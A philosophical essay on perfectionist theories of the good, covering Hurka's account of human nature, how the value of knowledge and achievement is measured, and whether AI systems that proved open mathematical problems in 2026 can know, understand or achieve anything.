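Devitt holds that a species' essence lies at least partly inside its members, probably mostly in their genes. Even if he is right, Hurka still needs that essence to include rationality. A child born with so little of her brain that she will never form a belief is still a human child, so rationality doesn't seem to be something every member of the species must have.

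Hurka could answer that by "human" he means a certain kind of mind and body rather than a biological species. He would then have to say that the child isn't human in the relevant sense, and that her good must come from something other than human nature. That is awkward but not contradictory.

It may be better to give up the demand for an essence, and perfectionists already disagree about how to characterise human nature, as Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity*. Bradford writes of "characteristic" human capacities, and Sher of fundamental ones, which nearly all people have and can hardly avoid exercising. Biologists accept that a trait can be typical of a species but missing in some of its members. But sex without regard to season is as characteristic of humans as any other trait, and Hurka's theory excluded it only because essence allowed no exceptions. A perfectionist who relaxes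 the standard to meet Kitcher's objection therefore needs another answer to Williams.

### The choice of explanations

Kitcher also questions whether the supposed essence explains what Hurka needs it to explain. Even if all humans are rational, other facts about them might explain their behaviour better. A neuroscientist can explain the mathematician's movements by what happened in her motor cortex, and a sociologist might explain her career by her parents' income. Neither needs to mention her reasons. Hurka saw this danger and titled one section of the book "The Wrong Explanations?".

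Neuroscience is probably not the most serious competitor to rational explanation. Two people who write out the same proof, one with a pen and the other at a keyboard, move different muscles, so an account of their muscle movements leaves out what they have in common. An explanation in terms of their beliefs and intentions covers both. A perfectionist can therefore say that rational explanations are the best ones for human *action*, even if individual muscle movements are best explained some other way.

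People run away out of fear, sulk out of pride and get married out of love, and these explanations are as general as the ones that cite beliefs. If they are among the best explanations, the human essence includes a capacity for pride, and developing it would be good in itself. Emotions do involve beliefs, since a person fears what she takes to be dangerous, but this shows only that rationality plays a part in fear. It gives no reason to leave the rest of fear out of the essence.

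Hurka himself now doubts this step. He still finds grounding the good in human nature appealing, but he is less confident that a dispassionate look at the best explanations of behaviour would identify all the properties worth developing and no others. This doubt doesn't depend on the biology of species, so it would remain even if Devitt were right.

### Fitting human nature to the goods

If the inquiry had instead found that the best explanations of human behaviour rely on a capacity for deceit, nobody would conclude that a life of skilful lying was a good one. In *Three arguments for perfectionism* (2010), Dorsey contends that we would never change our considered judgements about well-being because of a theory of human nature, however convincing. We would look for a different account of human nature or drop the principle.

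Von Kriegstein draws out what this does to the case for perfectionism. If its defenders are willing to adjust their account of human nature until it gives the goods they already believe in, then it is bound to give those goods, and the match is no evidence for the theory. Hurka's route to his criterion looks a bit like this. He rejected distinctiveness partly because it favoured fire-making, and bare essence because it included self-identity. (Only partly, because the objection that the human good shouldn't depend on dolphins doesn't assume any list of goods.)

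How much the charge of fine-tuning matters depends on why someone accepts the principle. Von Kriegstein distinguishes direct arguments, which give reasons for the principle itself, from indirect arguments, which recommend it because it has attractive results. The charge is serious for Bradford because she relies on an indirect argument. She thinks perfectionism is superior because it gives a single explanation for the various human goods. Hurka, however, spends the first part of his book defending the principle directly, and it is legitimate to refine the details of a principle that one already has reason to believe.

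So the direct case has to be good, but a reader may find it rather thin. Its most natural support is that different creatures have different goods. A horse does well by galloping around a field, while a person needs conversation and something to do. Their different natures might explain this, but a hedonist can say that horses and people enjoy different things, and a desire theorist can say that they want different things. Neither explanation needs the claim that developing one's nature is good in itself.

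In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford considers an objection like Dorsey's, that the perfectionist ideal can't be very plausible if people feel no pressure to call a strange property good when they learn that it belongs to human nature. She thinks perfectionism survives this objection. One consideration in her favor is that such discoveries are hard to imagine properly. If deceit were essential to humans, there could be no honest people, and explanations of friendship and science would all have to mention lying. We formed our low opinion of deceit in a world where people can do without it. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuition about deceit, but not a reason to think deceit would be good.

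Critics also complain that perfectionists' list of goods leaves out pleasure. Bradford answers that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is itself fundamental to human nature. Dorsey later replied that an account of human nature broad enough to include this would readmit Williams's examples, so that a person interested in sex only in winter would be failing to exercise a human capacity. A perfectionist needs an account narrow enough to exclude the silly properties and broad enough to include pleasure. Nobody has proved that she can't do both, but she would have to do it without relying on prior judgments about which things are good.

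### The goods without the derivation

In *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, David Brink finds in Aristotle, Mill and T.H. Green a perfectionism that starts from a normative conception of human nature, as personality or agency. This approach doesn't depend on whether *Homo sapiens* has an essence. But it gives up much of what made Hurka's derivation interesting, which was that it explained the good through facts that someone without any values could discover.

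In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing proposes that perfectionism should explain why certain properties make things good for people, rather than offer a rival account of which properties do so. A hedonist could then also be a perfectionist, if human nature explained why pleasure is good for us. This may save the link between nature and the good, but it gives no special support to the claim that knowledge and achievement are good.

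Hurka chose a simpler solution and became a broad perfectionist. The structure of his book made this easy. Three chapters concern human nature, and the next eight develop a theory of perfectionist goods that could rest on human nature but that he thought one could also defend without it. He still accepts what he said there about knowledge and achievement, but now thinks it best to value them in their own right. He can also include virtue, which didn't fit the narrow theory.

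His reason for the change applies beyond perfectionism. Hurka distinguishes two ways of explaining moral judgements. "Foundational" theories derive them from some other subject, such as human nature or the choices of rational contractors. "Structural" theories connect them to more abstract principles about the same subject, as when he treats benevolence and the love of knowledge as cases of one virtue, loving what is good. He thinks that foundational arguments rarely succeed, and that many of them implicitly rely on what they are supposed to prove. A structural explanation will not persuade someone who sees no value in knowledge, and Hurka admits that explanations of this kind have this limit.

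Kitcher took the failure of Hurka's derivation to count against objective theories of the good more generally. That follows only if an objective good must get its value from human nature, which broad perfectionists deny. Their view does have a weakness, since at some point they simply have to say that understanding is worth having and that fire-making, apart from the warmth, is not. The weakness seems smaller when their view is compared with the narrow theory. Philosophers revise that theory's account of human nature whenever it favours fire-making, so the account doesn't explain very well why fire-making has no value.

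Dorsey has since suggested that perfectionists still appeal to a being's nature, but to its nature as a valuer, whatever its species. A broad perfectionist needs no such substitute for human nature, and she has no reason to think a mind's understanding is less valuable because the mind isn't human.

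## How knowledge and achievement are measured

Someone who memorised a telephone directory would know hundreds of thousands of truths, probably more than she'd pick up from a degree in physics. Hardly anyone thinks this would do much for her life. So if knowledge is good in itself, perfectionists have to explain why some of it is worth so little. Hurka (2024), in lectures at Oxford that update two chapters of his 1993 book, recalls facing a version of the problem at a Harvard job interview with Robert Nozick: is it intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island? He admits that he didn't have a very good answer ready. (He didn't get the job.)

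Hurka dislikes the idea that a truth has to reach some threshold of importance before knowing it has any value, because a huge number of truths just below the threshold would then be worth less than a single truth just above it. He gives every item of knowledge some value, but he sorts truths into kinds and lets each further truth of the same kind add less than the one before. The entries in a telephone directory are all of one kind, so the thousandth adds next to nothing. He concedes that this sorting reflects a prior judgement that it's better to know a variety of things, rather than divisions found in nature.

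### Extent and dominance

According to Hurka, one law of physics is worth more than one telephone number because the law is more general. Sorting truths into kinds doesn't explain this difference in value. Hurka distinguishes two sorts of generality, which he called extent and dominance in 1993 and calls intrinsic and relative generality in the lectures.

A belief's extent is how much of the world and of time it covers. The law of gravitation covers every object at every moment, while a telephone number covers one household until it moves. Goals also have extent. Building a railway that a country will use for a century is a goal of greater extent than catching the 8.15 train. Hurka gives two reasons for valuing extent. First, thinking and planning beyond one's surroundings uses rational powers that other animals lack. Second, if knowledge is a match between a mind and the world, a mind that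 grasps a law matches more of the world. But he holds that additional extent adds less and less value, up to a ceiling, because if value rose in proportion to extent, one law about all matter would be worth astronomically more than any particular fact.

Kraut, reviewing Hurka's 2011 book *The Best Things in Life*, doubts that extent matters at all. He thinks that knowing a count of all the grass in the universe would be no better than knowing a count of the grass on one lawn, even if distant planets had lawns too. He also thinks that Hurka must rank being mayor of Los Angeles above being mayor of Chicago, other things being equal, because Los Angeles has more people. The grass example is hard to answer. It suggests that people admire the law of gravitation mainly for what it explains, and a count of grass explains nothing. Hurka isn't sure how much weight extent should have, and suspects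 that dominance matters more.

A belief's dominance is the number of other beliefs that its owner has used it to explain. A student who learns Newton's law for an exam and never applies it has a belief with enormous extent and no dominance. The opposite is also possible. On a hike north of Toronto, Hurka came across a pond that university biologists were studying. They would have known how changes in the water's temperature affected one species after another, so their knowledge covered very little of the world but explained a lot about the pond.

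Goals are connected as means and ends. A goal dominates the other goals that someone achieves as means to it. Standing on a particular summit on a particular day is a goal of tiny extent, but it may dominate hundreds of others that the climber has to achieve first. A member of parliament can change a whole society for decades by casting one vote, and that goal has great extent but dominates hardly any others.

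### A score for organised beliefs

Hurka illustrates dominance with a scoring rule he calls simple-minded. Each belief gets one point for itself and one for every other belief it explains, directly or through other beliefs.

Seven unconnected beliefs score 7. The same seven score 17 if they form a tree with three levels, where the top belief explains two others and each of those explains two more. The four beliefs at the bottom score 1 each, the two in the middle score 3 each, and the top one scores 7. Hurka stops at seven beliefs, but the same arithmetic works for larger trees. A fourth level brings the number of beliefs to fifteen and the score to 49 (8 + 12 + 14 + 15).

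| Arrangement | Beliefs | Score | Score per belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| One belief explains the other six | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Tree with three levels | 7 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Tree with four levels | 15 | 49 | 3.3 |
| Tree with ten levels | 1,023 | 9,217 | 9.0 |

Roughly doubling the number of beliefs, from seven to fifteen, nearly triples the score. In general, a tree with $n$ levels contains $2^n - 1$ beliefs and scores $(n-1)2^n + 1$, so the average score per belief rises as the tree grows.

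This scoring favours larger minds if they are well organised. Fifteen unconnected beliefs score only 15, which is less than the tree of seven. Two separate trees of seven score 34, whether they are in one head or two. Adding a fifteenth belief that explains everything in both trees raises the total to 49, because that belief is worth 15 points by itself. Nobody can have that belief, with all its connections, unless she also has the fourteen beliefs below it, so two smaller minds with one tree each can't score 49 between them.

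Hurka attaches no significance to the particular numbers, and the rule has at least one consequence that looks wrong. Seven beliefs in a single chain, each explaining the next, score 28, although few people would think this chain shows more understanding than the tree. Hurka also wants to give extra credit for precision and for explaining different kinds of truth, as Newton did when he brought falling bodies and planets under one law. If a larger mind mostly learns more truths of the same kinds, its score could grow more slowly than its size. It seems safe to conclude only that organised knowledge is better than the same amount of disorganised knowledge, and that a unifying idea is worth more when there is more for it to unify.

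Kraut complains that Hurka's measure ranks theoretical physicists above everyone else. A historian of Nazi Germany may explain events by accidental combinations of causes rather than a hierarchy of laws. But Hurka's scoring rule can give such an explanation the same score as one based on a law. A law that explains five events scores 6 and the events score 1 each, for a total of 11. Five independent causes that together explain one event score 2 each and the event scores 1, which also totals 11 (assuming that a partial cause counts as explaining its effect). Physicists may still score higher if their explanations have more levels.

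Kraut also points out that Aristotle spent his time well in studying animals, even though his biology rested on a false theory, with permanent species and an unmoved mover. In the Oxford lectures, Hurka supposes that a justified false belief has perhaps half the value of knowledge, which suggests a reply. If the top belief in the tree of seven is justified but false, as are the beliefs about what it explains, it scores 3.5 instead of 7. The beliefs below it still score ten in total, and would do so even if the top belief were both false and unjustified.

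### Achievement as effort

The same rule can also be applied to plans. If seven goals form a tree, with the lower ones as means to the higher ones, achieving them all scores 17. On this measure, the value of an achievement depends on how complex it is, whereas in Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) it depends mainly on how hard the achiever had to try.

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product can be something separate, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a performance. The product needn't be valuable, since there is nothing valuable about merely being on top of Everest. Climbing Everest is an achievement, while reaching the top by helicopter isn't much of one, and Bradford thinks the difference is difficulty. The competence requirement excludes people who succeed without understanding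 what they are doing, but it allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

Bradford defines difficulty as effort, so tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, though it isn't for most people. She explains the value of effort by adding the will to the list of characteristic human capacities. Trying hard exercises the will, competence exercises reason, and an achievement unites the two in one process that is worth more than they would be separately.

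Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018) retells Bradford's main example, in which Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual ups and downs, but Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford judges Jones's achievement to be greater and, since the novels are equally good, attributes the difference to the effort.

### One theorem, proved twice

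Suppose the mathematician who struggled for thirty years has a rival who finds the same proof in a weekend, going through the same intermediate results with little effort. Under Hurka's measure, the two proofs are equally valuable achievements, because the structure of goals is the same and both people end up with the same understanding. On Bradford's account, the thirty-year proof is a great achievement, and the weekend proof may not be an achievement for the rival at all, although he has reasoned well and Bradford counts that as good.

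Many people will side with Bradford here, at least to the extent of admiring the struggle more. But her account also has the consequence that a child who sweats over a simple sum may achieve as much as a mathematician who discovers a new proof, if they try equally hard. Hirji calls this remarkably egalitarian. It certainly removes any advantage that a more powerful mind might have. A being that found everything easy would have no achievements, however much it produced. On Hurka's measure, such a being could achieve a great deal. (Whether a machine that produces a proof achieves anything is a separate question.)

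Hurka's best argument against the effort account is that it fails to explain the value of practice. Skill lets people do the same things with less effort, or harder things with the same effort. If effort determines the value of what they do, neither is an improvement, and a violinist who has mastered her instrument should give it up for something she's bad at. Yet serious musicians and chess players want to get better so that they can do more complex things.

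Bradford considers a virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice without effort. She replies that people call the performance an achievement because it would be difficult for other violinists, even very good ones, but that it is not an achievement for him. She could add that his years of training were an achievement. Hirji asks what happens if he injures his wrist just before the concert and cannot play. His training is the same, but he seems to have achieved less than if he had played. This is a good objection, and it shows that the performance itself adds to what he achieves.

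Bradford also objects to complexity, because ordinary conversation in English is extremely complex but nobody thinks of it as an achievement. Hurka accepts that it is a significant achievement. Its value is easy to overlook because nearly everyone can do it, so it doesn't make one human life better than another. He also grants that simple but effortful successes, such as Jim's shoelaces, may have value. He claims that complexity has a value that Bradford leaves out, which is easier to defend than the claim that effort has no value.

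### Obstacles and talent

Some effort has little to do with the activity it makes possible. Jones has to grieve and find somewhere to live, and neither is part of writing a novel. Hirji develops the point with an example from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and time to write, while Judith has to do household chores, is forced to marry, and writes only some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith faces more difficulty, the effort account implies that her achievement is more valuable in itself than William's, and more valuable than it would have been if she'd been free to write well. This seems backwards, because the tragedy of Judith's life is that she never gets to write the poems she could have written.

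Hirji proposes that an achievement must test the limit of one of the agent's capacities, whether or not this takes effort. Judith's sonnets show great force of will, but they don't come near the limit of her creative ability. The virtuoso can come near the limit of his musical ability without straining. Since limits differ from person to person, Jim's tying his shoelaces can still count as an achievement. Hirji accepts that, on this view, we can't say whether Judith, Smith or Jones achieved most overall, and can only judge their achievements relative to particular capacities.

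Her account keeps some of Bradford's egalitarianism. If two songwriters of unequal talent both write the best songs they can, they have achieved equally much as songwriters, even if only one writes masterpieces. Whether a superior mind can produce superior achievements therefore depends on how far achievement is measured against a person's own abilities, which the examples don't settle. They support measuring people partly this way, but the desire to do objectively harder things makes sense only if some of an achievement's value doesn't depend on the achiever's abilities.

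### Pointless, clumsy and evil projects

On Bradford's view, washing clothes with a washboard has some value even for someone who owns a washing machine, because it takes a lot of effort, but there are nearly always more valuable achievements to pursue. She points out that people do similar things all the time, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily buy better. Because they do it in their leisure time, they presumably think it's worth doing for its own sake.

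Her evidence from hobbies may support Hurka better than it supports her. Brewing is complicated and varied, and people can get better at it. Almost nobody spends weekends counting grains of sand, which would take at least as much effort. Hurka gives little credit to repetitive work, such as work on an assembly line, or to knowing a telephone directory, because the parts of each are nearly all of one kind.

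Measuring complexity also raises problems. The simple scoring rule ranks a clumsy proof with forty lemmas above an elegant proof with three, because the clumsy one involves more goals. Mathematicians would disagree. Hurka replies that an elegant step often achieves several things at once, and that the measure should credit this, but he isn't certain how to combine that credit with the credit for complexity. Until someone works this out, his measure misranks a good deal of mathematics.

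Kraut raises a different worry, about the goal. He imagines someone who carefully demolishes every building in the world and preserves the materials, for no purpose. The plan would be immensely complex, so Hurka must regard it as a considerable achievement. Kraut thinks that carrying out a complicated plan is good only if it develops abilities worth having. The philosopher James Griffin went further and required an achievement to have a good goal.

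Hurka rejects Griffin's requirement because of games. Following Bernard Suits's book *The Grasshopper*, he describes a game as the pursuit of a trivial goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means. In golf, the goal of getting a ball into a hole is trivial, and the rules forbid walking down the fairway and dropping it in. If people are right to admire great golfers, the value must lie in how they reach the goal. Kraut agrees that games can be good for people and explains this by the abilities they develop. Their views are closer than they seem, since a plan with many varied steps will nearly always exercise practical reason. When a scientist pursues a goal that is good in itself, such as new knowledge, Hurka thinks the knowledge and the virtue of loving it add value but don't make the achievement greater.

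Evil goals are the hardest cases. Moore (2024), in a report on the lectures, notes that achieving a morally good goal might be no more of an achievement than achieving an evil one. Suppose someone carries out an intricate plan to torture thousands of people. Hurka considers two responses: the achievement may be good but outweighed by the vice, or the evil of the goal may cancel the achievement's value. He admits that it's harder to guarantee that vice will outweigh achievement than that it will outweigh a sadist's pleasure. The second response avoids this problem, and it seems worth accepting even though it makes the content of a goal matter in at least this case.

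### The well-rounded life

A person can score very high in one field and have little else in her life. In 1993 Hurka defended a way of comparing goods, which he calls balancing, in which an extra unit of knowledge or achievement is worth more to someone who has relatively little of it. The two therefore don't trade at a fixed rate. He treats theoretical and practical excellence as roughly equal in value, and physical excellence as worth less.

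A made-up formula shows how balancing works. It multiplies a person's units of knowledge by her units of achievement and takes the square root. Someone with 9 units of one and 1 of the other gets 3, while someone with 5 of each gets 5, although both have 10 units in total.

Although the formula rewards balance, it doesn't always favour dabbling, because most things take years to learn and a person who divides her time among too many of them may never get far with any. If concentration brings a specialist 16 units of knowledge and 4 of achievement, while a dabbler stays at 5 and 5, the formula gives the specialist 8 and the dabbler 5. But balance can also help people achieve more, and Hurka concludes that most people would do best to specialise moderately. Dominance is a further reason to specialise, because a new belief adds most when it connects many beliefs that a person already has.

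A similar choice arises between unity and variety over time. Hurka values long-term goals, as Nietzsche did, and he counts everything a person does for a goal, whenever she does it, toward that goal's dominance. Otherwise spending four years on one project would have no more value than starting a new one every year. But people who keep changing direction may do better work at each stage. Hurka contrasts B.B. King, who played the blues in much the same way throughout his career, with Picasso and Bob Dylan, who kept changing their styles. He adds that a unified life may not be the best one if a person gives up a lot of pleasure or knowledge for it. This may be true of the mathematician, who spent thirty years on a single goal.

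## Whether AI systems can know and achieve

The mathematician's rival needed a weekend to find the proof that took her thirty years. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied several hundred new results in October 2026, reports that an unreleased AI model needed much less. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's products. If knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, it matters whether the model has either.

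To know something, one must have a true belief and a justification for it. Understanding a subject also requires grasping how its truths explain one another. To achieve something, one must have a goal and some competence in pursuing it, and on Bradford's account one must also try hard. Many people would add that one must be conscious.

### Open problems solved in 2026

The best-documented test comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, some important and some that hardly anyone had tried. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he thought significant and difficult. His minimum standard, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), was that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Systems had $300 and 72 hours per problem, and had to write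 their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Each of five models had one attempt at each problem. Four solved none, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch AI, a research organisation, then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets outside the benchmark, and it solved three more. All of this cost over $220,000, mostly for Astra's failed attempts at the other problems.

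| Erdős problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

OpenAI's October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, and is harder to assess. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. The company also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in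 Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat that claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

Lean removes most doubt about whether a proof's steps are valid. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, but no one had yet confirmed that the statements matched. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 problems, or about a third. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that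 stumped researchers*.

By 29 October, Epoch AI had listed solutions to 17 of its 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's release. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

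Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports this and adds that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the 17 million lines of Lean code and found every step valid. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation. Anthropic's proof has passed outside machine checks, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

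### Belief and justification

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state is a belief if it plays the role of one, which is to respond to evidence and guide inference and action. By that standard, an AI system that proves a lemma, relies on it later and stops looking for counterexamples seems to believe the lemma.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this way of thinking is a category mistake. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge. Someone who can't defend her claim loses her entitlement to it. Fenoglio thinks language models, however capable, produce sentences without taking on any commitments, because only people decide whether the sentences are correct and answer for the consequences.

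Some research on what happens inside models seems to count against Fenoglio. He describes experiments in which Lindsey planted the representation of a known concept in a model's internal activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about itself. Lindsey found that models had a limited ability to introspect, which was highly unreliable and varied with the context. Other researchers have found that models can estimate, to some extent, what they know. Fenoglio replies that these findings are facts about causes, and that even a perfectly reliable report isn't a commitment.

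Fenoglio's standard may be right for assertion but seems too demanding for belief. A dog that goes to its bowl because it thinks there is food there has taken on no commitments, yet Hurka credits it with a simple form of theoretical reason. If knowledge is good because a mind matches the world, the mind needs states that can match the world or fail to. Lindsey's experiments are modest evidence that models have internal states with content. Fenoglio's point about accountability is stronger, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a place in the practice of challenging and defending claims.

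If the model has beliefs, some of them are very well justified. Epoch AI's agent could use Lean while it worked, so by the time it finished a proof, it had better grounds for the theorem than people have for most of their beliefs. The claims in the unformalised manuscripts are less well justified, as the sign error showed.

Justification doesn't require originality, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't come across. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Still, a model that finds a sound proof in a published paper can know the theorem as well as one that works it out, though it lacks the achievement of proving it.

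### Understanding

John Searle's Chinese Room is the standard argument that computers understand nothing. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and his answers persuade people outside the room that he understands Chinese. The argument is stronger for words like "bread" than for pure mathematics, where much of understanding is grasping how statements depend on one another. A system that can find and use those dependencies has at least a large part of a mathematician's understanding.

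Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, and credits the model with "superhuman patience" in assembling pieces rather than with an intellectual leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result creative as well as elementary. Joining two bodies of work is a good part of what counts on Hurka's measure of organised knowledge, whether or not it takes a leap. Root.cz reports that many of the November results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors. If mathematicians confirm this, it will be better evidence of understanding than any single theorem, because the framework would unify results that had seemed separate.

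There is also evidence on the other side. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the accompanying paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, a person who understood her proof would normally notice if she had written up a different one.

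I would put less weight on complaints about the prose, and so should anyone who has refereed mathematics papers.

 

*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a mathematician told the writer, his colleague, that as a journal editor he would have rejected one of the October papers as unintelligible. But many people who understand their subject write about it badly.

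The human case is clearer. The five physicists have good reason to believe that Yang-Mills theory is sound, but they don't fully understand why. Hurka's scoring rule gives them credit for the theorem and for whatever they use it to explain, but not for the hundreds of intermediate results that explain the theorem, because they haven't grasped them. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned that AI companies were closing lines of inquiry without producing understanding. If the model doesn't understand its proofs either, most of what a perfectionist values in mathematical knowledge doesn't yet exist in anyone's mind.

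### Goals and effort

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes a popular view on which to desire something is to be motivated to do what you believe will bring it about. An AI system could easily have desires of this kind, as could a company like Microsoft. Mogensen thinks desires that involve a positive emotion towards their object matter more for welfare. The distinction explains how someone can go to a dull meeting on purpose without wanting to. Motivation seems to be enough for achievement, though, since the joyless mathematician proved her theorem even though she may have had no warm feelings about it for years.

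A model's solution may count as an achievement even if the goal wasn't its own. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. Supervisors often give problems to graduate students, who still get credit for solving them. Hurka also finds most of an achievement's value in the subordinate goals, which a one-line instruction doesn't supply. The model had to decide which lemmas to prove and in what order. The comparison with students is imperfect because a student can refuse a problem or come to care about it, and it is unclear whether a model can do either.

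Effort is harder to find in an AI system. A system can use a lot of computing power without trying hard, just as an electric heater can use a lot of electricity without trying hard. A person who checks ten thousand cases needs willpower because she gets bored and tired. If the model can check them without effort, then on Bradford's account its proof is no more an achievement than the virtuoso's effortless caprice. A defender of Bradford could measure effort by the share of available resources that a system uses. Astra spent $247 of its $300 limit on problem 126 in the benchmark run. But Epoch AI chose the limit, and doubling it would have halved the share without changing anything Astra did.

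Hurka's measure credits the model much more readily, because it depends on the structure of goals and not on strain. A 1,147-page proof must contain a very large hierarchy of goals. Lines of code are a poor guide to the hierarchy's size. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. To get credit on Hurka's measure, the model must pursue those goals, which requires a functionalist account of goals to be roughly right, but it doesn't need a will that can struggle.

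Hirji proposes that an achievement tests the limit of a capacity, and this criterion allows finer distinctions. Astra solved problem 126 every time it tried and problem 548 once in three attempts. The proof of problem 548 was probably nearer Astra's limit and so is a stronger candidate for an achievement for Astra, although three attempts are limited evidence.

### Who gets the credit

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced an earlier set of results, says that the company's system generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent this. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. This division fits Fenoglio's view that only people can be accountable, but it gives the system more credit than he would. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to credit its product.

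The people who built the model achieved something remarkable, but that doesn't mean they proved the theorems, any more than a teacher proves what her students go on to prove. A builder who can't follow the proof lacks the competence Bradford requires. Someone who types one prompt deserves little credit, because their plan has hardly any parts. Alpöge may deserve much more credit for the Riemann Hypothesis, depending on how much of the plan was his. Such mixed cases are becoming common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

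Earlier mathematicians can also claim part of the achievement. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On Hurka's measure, Balaban achieved the parts of the structure that he built, and whoever completed it achieved the rest.

The remaining possibility is that no one achieved the result. When the October release included a major advance towards the Riemann Hypothesis, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He may have meant only that the prize is for people. But if the model has no beliefs or goals, the result is impressive in the way that a canyon is, without being anyone's achievement.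 Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician van Doorn hurried to finish his projects before AI could overtake him because he wanted them to be "mine". His worry makes sense whether an AI's finishing them first would have been the AI's achievement or no one's.

### Whether the good needs a conscious subject

Suppose that a model knows and achieves a great deal but has no experiences at all. Is any of this good for it?

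One reason to say no is that nothing can be good for a thing that has no point of view. Imagine that an unconscious duplicate replaced the mathematician on her first day and filled the same notebooks for thirty years. Perfectionists say that the mathematician's work could be good for her even if she didn't enjoy it, but there seems to be nobody for the duplicate's work to be good for. Perfectionists can therefore make consciousness a condition for having any welfare, without adding it to the list of goods. This condition also excludes companies from having welfare. Microsoft arguably has goals and achieves many of them, but few people think that this benefits Microsoft itself, apart from the people involved in it.

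In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. Most doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience. The survey is weak evidence against this possibility because, as Caviola and Saad point out, the answers didn't reflect the existing arguments for it very well.

Mogensen offers one of those arguments, which starts from the premise that anything that can be harmed or benefited deserves some moral concern. If the desire theory is right and a being without consciousness can have desires, it can benefit and so deserves some concern. Mogensen doesn't quite accept the argument in this form, partly because he thinks the desires that matter involve emotion or some similar state. He then asks whether such states can be unconscious. A driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour may be terrified but attend only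 to stopping the car, and discover afterwards that she was screaming. Perhaps she didn't consciously feel the fear. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, replies that the driver is normally conscious, so we may not learn much from the example about a being that never is. Mogensen himself regards such cases as reasons for uncertainty rather than proof.

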